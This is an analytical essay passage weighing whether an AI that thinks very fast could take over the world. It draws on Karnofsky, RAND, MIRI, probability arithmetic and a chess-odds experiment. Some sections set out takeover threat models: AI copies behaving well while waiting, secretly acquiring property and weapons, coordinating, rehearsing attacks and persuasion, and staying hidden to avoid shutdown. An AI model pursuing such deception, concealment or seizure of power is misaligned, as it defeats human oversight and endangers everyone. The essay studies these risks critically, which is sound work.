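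Hanson did allow for large inequalities. If one group made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already far cheaper than human workers, it could gain enormous wealth. If it also saw the world as its enemy, it might turn that wealth into military power. Yudkowsky thought the danger did not depend on such an attitude. He thought sharing technology would keep everyone level in nanotechnology, but that AI had "upward cliffs", where one more discovery lets a single project take over even if the projects had been sharing until then.

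The size of a discovery determines whether it produces an upward cliff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later compared the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of foom as an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver decades of technology in a short time. Such an AI thinks better as well as faster. The debate gives little reason to expect an upward cliff for a mind that is only a fast version of its opponents.

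### Three hundred million Elon Musks

In a third forum discussion, one participant imagined 300 million copies of Elon Musk going to war with the United States. He thought the copies would win easily because they would do science faster, invent better weapons and run everything more competently. He also thought a much smaller number would probably be enough.

Another participant disagreed. Musk is very good at making money and running companies, but a war needs a wider range of abilities than any one person has. An AI would also depend on people to run its infrastructure, at least until machines could do every industrial job.

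The example favors the challenger more than it seems to. A nation of 300 million normally has land, farms, ports and factories, so the two sides start with similar resources and differ mainly in talent. The fast mind has no land, is no longer more talented than its opponents, and runs on a computer they can unplug. A closer comparison would have the 300 million Musks running on servers in Virginia and needing to earn the money to rent them.

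Even a technological lead may not decide a war between industrial countries. Germany built more than 1,400 Me 262s, among the first jet fighters to see combat, when most of its enemies flew propeller aircraft. Fuel, reliable engines and trained pilots were so scarce that only a few hundred of the jets fought. Germany was also badly outnumbered by then, and the jets came late, so better technology had less chance of changing the outcome than it would have had in a more even war. A fast mind that started with nothing would be even further behind its opponents in production than Germany was.

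In the same discussion, one participant gave a purer example of speed. He asked what he could do with 100 copies of himself, an internet connection and a century to think for every second that passed. That is a speedup of about 3.2 billion. Together, the copies would do 860 million years of thinking in a day, but each would wait a hundred years for a web page that took one second to load. He clearly expected readers to agree that he could take over the world. The person he was answering gave a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage was possible for *any* level of intelligence.

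### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could take over without superintelligence or extreme speed. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes only that AI systems can do what a skilled person can do from a computer, that there are very many of them, and that they cooperate against us.

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky calculates, using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that if the first human-level system arrives around 2036, its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.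 The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

To compare this with the case from speed, suppose there are 300 million copies and each thinks at human speed.

| | One mind at 1,000,000× | One mind at 1,000,000,000× | 300 million copies at 1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total thinking in a day | 2,700 years | 2.7 million years | 820,000 years |
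| Longest single line of thought in a day | 2,700 years | 2.7 million years | 1 day |
| Conversations it could hold at once | 1 million | 1 billion | 300 million |
| How long an hour's delay seems | 114 years | 114,000 years | 1 hour |

Together, the copies do 300 times as much thinking as one mind sped up a million times. They can't do 2,700 years of consecutive reasoning overnight, but a takeover may not require that. The copies would probably be more useful for recruiting people, running companies and operating machines, and they could keep working if their enemies destroyed one data centre.

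Karnofsky expects people to help AI grow. Companies would install it throughout the economy because doing so was profitable, and might let it operate robots, vehicles and military drones. Most of the AIs would behave well while they waited, like citizens who hate their government but don't want to start a hopeless revolt. They would try to get property that people could not easily shut down, perhaps by recruiting someone to buy it for them, and use it to build up money and weapons. If the property became dangerous enough, governments might hesitate to attack it.

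He considers the objection that other AIs would keep the balance of power. He answers that the balance won't help if the AIs coordinate with one another, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans. His argument depends mostly on the assumption that they coordinate. He states it openly at the start, where he asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. If the AIs are on different sides, or many of them are loyal to people, they strengthen the defence as well as the attack.

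Copies of an AI might not stay united. In the exchange about stolen computers, an opponent argued that copies of a person would soon have different experiences and become different people, as hard to coordinate as strangers. Copies of a trained AI may stay more alike, since they don't have to be left to build up separate experiences. A single fast mind would have no copies to coordinate with, but it would have to stay consistent with its own earlier decisions through 2,700 years of thinking each day.

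Karnofsky's argument fails if the AIs lack the numbers, the cooperation or the place in the economy that he assumes, but he doesn't assume extreme speed. He also doesn't claim that the AIs would almost certainly win. He writes in his title that AI *could* defeat us, and he accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs.

### Is it enough to frighten people into surrender?

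A 2025 RAND study led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team asked whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably fail to kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But the team thought a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, and that deliberate climate change on an enormous industrial scale could make the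 planet uninhabitable. Both plans would be extremely hard to carry out, but the team could not rule them out, so its original hypothesis did not fully hold.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It must have extinction as its goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing, and be able to keep operating after society begins to collapse. Faster thinking would help it persuade people and take over systems that a computer attack can reach. It would help much less with the last requirement, which depends on robots, power and spare parts.

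The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everybody. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. The paper argues that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

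The reply is right that a takeover requires control, and RAND's figures for survivors do not show that the survivors would be free. But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how little force is enough. Germany already had soldiers and tanks deep inside the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb other cities. Later that year it began the Blitz, which killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, a share of the population about seven times as large as the Rotterdam bombing killed in the Netherlands. Britain did not surrender, and Germany had no army there to accept a surrender or enforce one. The Dutch government went on fighting from London, and the occupation ended after five years.

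## Do many possible routes to victory make it nearly certain?

An AI that failed to frighten a country into surrender might still bribe its generals, empty its banks or release a microbe. MIRI argues that humanity would lose because a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at the same time, and "only one of them needs to work" for everyone to die. Sceptics usually list everything that has to go right for the AI and multiply the probabilities. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but MIRI's approach can make victory look nearly certain, while the sceptics' approach can make it look unlikely.

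### Multiplying the steps

A takeover might require an AI to complete five steps: get enough computers, stay hidden, devise a plan that works, find people or machines to carry it out, and hold on to power afterwards. If each step has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, the AI would need about a 99 per cent chance at every step.

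A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used this method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought there was a 90 per cent chance that people would eventually build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training would fail to make them safe, and a 30 per cent chance that better methods would fail too. He gave a 40 per cent chance that nobody would catch the AIs and shut them down in time, and an 80 per cent chance that they could then defeat humanity. Multiplying these estimates gives 2.6 per cent.

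Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that this was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People who split an event into stages often forget how much they would learn from seeing the early stages happen, and they overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also dislike giving extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived three stages can probably survive the rest, and Trump won the nomination.

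Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still correct when every step is necessary. As one reader of the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* pointed out, the formula is always true if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but those probabilities are hard to choose. An AI that has secretly bought computers for a year has shown that it is good at deceiving people, so its chance of staying hidden for another month may be well above 90 per cent.

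Harms also used the sceptics' method against them. To stop a dangerous AI, people would have to be frightened by it, notice it in time, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, they would succeed only about a third of the time. They would fail to stop the AI in the other two-thirds of cases, which is frightening but far from 95 per cent.

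### Counting the routes

If an AI has ten independent routes to victory and each has a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The AI therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of winning, even though each route alone would probably fail. MIRI could be right about the outcome even if critics are right to doubt each scenario it describes.

The routes could also be very different. Harms notes that people might lose a war against AIs, lose an economic competition with them, or be talked into handing over the world. Defences against one may do little against the others.

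However, each route the AI prepares also gives people another chance to discover it. Suppose that preparing each of the same ten routes carries a 10 per cent risk of exposing the AI, and that people shut everything down if they find out. An AI that prepares one route then succeeds 27 per cent of the time. Preparing four raises the chance to 50 per cent, but preparing all ten lowers it to 34 per cent, because the AI is usually caught before it can act. If the risk of exposure is only 1 per cent per route, preparing all ten succeeds 88 per cent of the time. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be very hard to detect, so it would presumably assume the lower risk.

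The 97 per cent figure also depends on the routes being independent. If they succeed or fail together, ten routes are no better than one. But if the AI must complete every one of several steps, it is more likely to succeed when those steps tend to succeed or fail together.

| | Independent | Always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Five necessary steps, 90% each | 59% | 90% |
| Ten alternative routes, 30% each | 97% | 30% |

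Not knowing how hard takeovers are has a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that all the routes work half the time or that they all work only a tenth of the time. The average is still 30 per cent per route. But the chance that at least one of ten routes succeeds is 99.9 per cent if they work half the time and 65 per cent if they work a tenth of the time, so the overall chance falls from 97 per cent to about 83.

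### What every route needs

The simplest way for routes to be connected is to share a requirement. If all ten routes depend on one condition that has a 60 per cent chance of holding, the AI's chance of winning is 60 per cent of 97 per cent, or 58 per cent. A thousand more routes would raise it only to 60 per cent. For the ten routes to give a 95 per cent chance overall, the shared condition would need a probability of about 98 per cent.

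Speed does give an AI time to plan, which every route requires. An AI that thinks a million times faster could work through all ten plans in detail and prepare a fallback for each.

Thinking faster does not give an AI a way to act on the world, or tools that keep up with its thinking. Even a route to takeover that needs no factory requires working computers, a connection to the outside world, and a person or machine that responds.

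Good enough judgement is harder to classify. A fast mind can catch its own careless mistakes, but the same mind chooses all ten plans, and it may not notice that they are variations on one. If it is wrong about how governments react to threats, or about how well it has hidden itself, the error could ruin every plan that relies on that belief.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also argues from alternatives, but about an AI's abilities rather than its plans. It claims that an AI able to do science and engineering would have many advantages over people, and that several of them would each be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. Speed is the first example it gives. This comes close to a claim about speed alone, but an AI could outperform people without being able to overpower them. A chemist who worked a thousand times faster than her colleagues, for example, would outperform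 them all without having any military power.

The list of advantages also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that speed alone would be enough. If an AI had five advantages and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being enough, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one was. But an AI with only speed would lack the other four, so its chance would still be 50 per cent.

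### From a million to a billion

Making an AI a thousand times faster raises its chance of winning only if it was short of time to think. Suppose people discover the AI after 90 days. By then, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human has done about 246,000 years of thinking, and one that thinks a billion times faster has done about 246 million. If a good plan takes 10,000 years to work out, both have it within four days, so any difference between their chances must come from something other than the time needed to work out the plan.

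If the plan takes a million years of thinking, the extra speed helps because only the faster mind finishes in time. Nobody knows how much thinking a takeover would need, so we could treat every tenfold range between one year and a trillion years as equally likely. The million-fold mind would then have a 45 per cent chance of finishing within 90 days, and the billion-fold mind a 70 per cent chance. If the outside conditions hold with probability 60 per cent, their chances of winning are 27 and 42 per cent. That is a large gain, but even an infinitely fast mind would have only a 60 per cent chance of winning.

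Extra speed also matters in very short contests. During a ten-second computer attack, a mind a million times faster than a human's has 116 days to think, while one a billion times faster has 317 years. If finding the winning move takes ten years of thinking, and the move can be checked without running a slow program, only the faster mind will find it in time. Extra speed also matters against another AI that thinks ten million times faster than people.

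The faster mind could sometimes even have a worse chance, because it would need much more power, making it easier for people to notice and cut off.

### Chess against a stronger player

Defenders of near-certainty often compare the world to a chessboard. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, who says that chess programs beat any human even on a laptop, and asks us to extend that idea to the whole world. A beginner can be sure of losing to such a program without knowing which move will lose the game. MIRI adds that real life should be harder for people than chess because it gives a clever opponent far more options.

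Chess ratings show how reliably a much stronger player can win. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal estimated his own rating at about 1,100 and the program Stockfish 14's at 3,549. The formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million. He thought his real chance was even lower and would depend on stumbling on a bug.

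He then played Stockfish with some of its pieces missing.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's result |
|---|---|
| Rook | Won about 2%, with the first win after some 50 games |
| Two bishops | Won about half of a few games |
| Queen | Won 9 of 10 |

With the extra queen, he avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could, until Stockfish had too few left to set traps. He still won easily when he gave the program longer to think, so the extra time did not make up for being a queen down.

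titotal doesn't claim to know what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with AI. Real conflicts involve secrets, betrayal and new technology, which he thinks favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, people might have much more than a queen's advantage if they caught the AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity. One of his readers objected that a clever AI would make sure nobody caught it early. That is a reasonable reply, but the AI's success then depends on secrecy as well as skill.

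A later program, LeelaQueenOdds, made the experiment look less reassuring. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, it plays without a queen and still easily beats players at titotal's level. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it passes up traps that a perfect player would avoid. LeelaQueenOdds trained against a model of strong human players and learned which positions people get wrong. An advantage that seems safe against one opponent may therefore be too small against another that has learned which mistakes people make.

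titotal's childhood offers a similar warning. His father used to play him without a queen, and the boy still lost many of the games, because an extra piece is worth little to someone who doesn't know how to use it. People have a great deal of experience in using armies and power stations, but none in using them against a mind like this.

### The first attempt

LeelaQueenOdds learned about human weaknesses in training. A chess program can play millions of practice games because the rules are known and losing a game does no harm. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, asks in his draft essay *Wizards and prophets of AI* whether a rogue AI would succeed on its first try, since even geniuses usually don't. One reader answered that a professional chess player would easily beat him on the first try. The reply was that the professional has played chess many times before and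 the real world is messier than chess.

A fast mind could practise parts of a takeover. It could try computer attacks on copies of its targets and test ways of persuading people on volunteers who didn't know the conversations' purpose. Small failures would often go unnoticed. But nobody can rehearse how every government would react to an event that has never happened, and a simulation would include any mistakes the mind already made about governments.

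MIRI itself stresses how hard it is for people to succeed on a first attempt. It says, as in Yudkowsky's story of the dragon, that researchers must get an AI's goals right on the "first critical try". Doomimir, a pessimist in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, makes the same argument. He supposes that two dozen things change when an AI becomes powerful enough to win, and says people could not prepare for all of them correctly the first time.

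A takeover would be just as new to the AI. If its plan had two dozen parts that all had to work, each with an independent 95 per cent chance, the plan would work 29 per cent of the time. For the plan to have a 95 per cent chance, each part would need a chance of about 99.8 per cent.

The other character in the dialogue, Simplicia, suspects that Doomimir is committing the multiple stage fallacy. AI can make attractive pictures because the same general ability helps it with hands, birds, colours and composition. Someone who treated each of these as a separate requirement could have argued that it would never succeed. General ability could help an AI's takeover plan in the same way, so 29 per cent may be much too low. But a mind in the speed-only case has an able human's general ability, and able humans often fail at their first attempt at something large.

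An AI that waits until it expects to win will succeed in a larger share of its attempts, but a good chance may never come, or the AI may be switched off first.

Humanity's chances also depend on what happens after a takeover attempt fails. One of Crawford's readers predicted that developers would fix the fault and carry on until they built an AI that succeeded. If each new AI had only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, 29 attempts would bring the total risk to 95 per cent. This is a strong reason for alarm about building such machines repeatedly, but it doesn't make any one of them nearly certain to succeed.

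### What probabilities have people given?

Published estimates of the danger from AI range from under 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent because he thinks most of the ways AI could develop end badly.

| Who | Probability | Of what | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
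| MIRI's research leadership | Upward of 90% | Extinction, if governments do not act aggressively and soon | MIRI |
| Nate Soares | Over 90% | Ruin from AI in our lifetimes | So8res |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% in one statement, over 50% in another | Extinction within 20 years; "the existential threat" | MIRI |
| Jan Leike, former head of an OpenAI safety team | 10–90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | MIRI |
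| Scott Alexander, blogger | 33% | AI killing everyone | *Wizards and prophets of AI* |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Extinction or loss of control through misaligned AI | Harms |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | Under 2%, by implication | AI killing everyone | *Wizards and prophets of AI* |

A reader of Harms's reply cited a survey of thousands of AI experts in which the median estimate was 5 per cent. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks we can't know, and Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that his team at RAND doubted such predictions were useful for making policy. Yudkowsky avoids giving a figure, but Harms guesses that he would say about 99 per cent if someone built a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment.

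These estimates of overall risk combine the chance that people build such an AI, the chance that it turns against them and the chance that it wins. Each is based on whatever mix of speed, numbers and quality the forecaster expects. None of these estimates, or the others usually quoted in this debate, is for a mind whose only advantage is speed, so neither a high nor a low figure shows whether speed alone would be enough.

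Bentham's Bulldog's overall estimate is among the lowest, but he gives the AI an 80 per cent chance of being able to win once it exists, has the wrong goals and has escaped being shut down. That leaves a one in five chance that even a superintelligence could not win. It might need experiments that it can't hide, or there might be no cheap weapon capable of killing everyone.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts this because John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially as a mind with no body, connected to a computer. Harms replies that an AI would be less limited, because software can copy itself, move around the world almost instantly and operate machines. Harms agrees that building the atomic bomb and taking people to the Moon required ambition, teamwork, money and labour as well as intelligence, but he expects an AI to acquire them all.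 Thinking a million times faster would give von Neumann more time to work out how to get the money and labour, but he would still have to get them from people.
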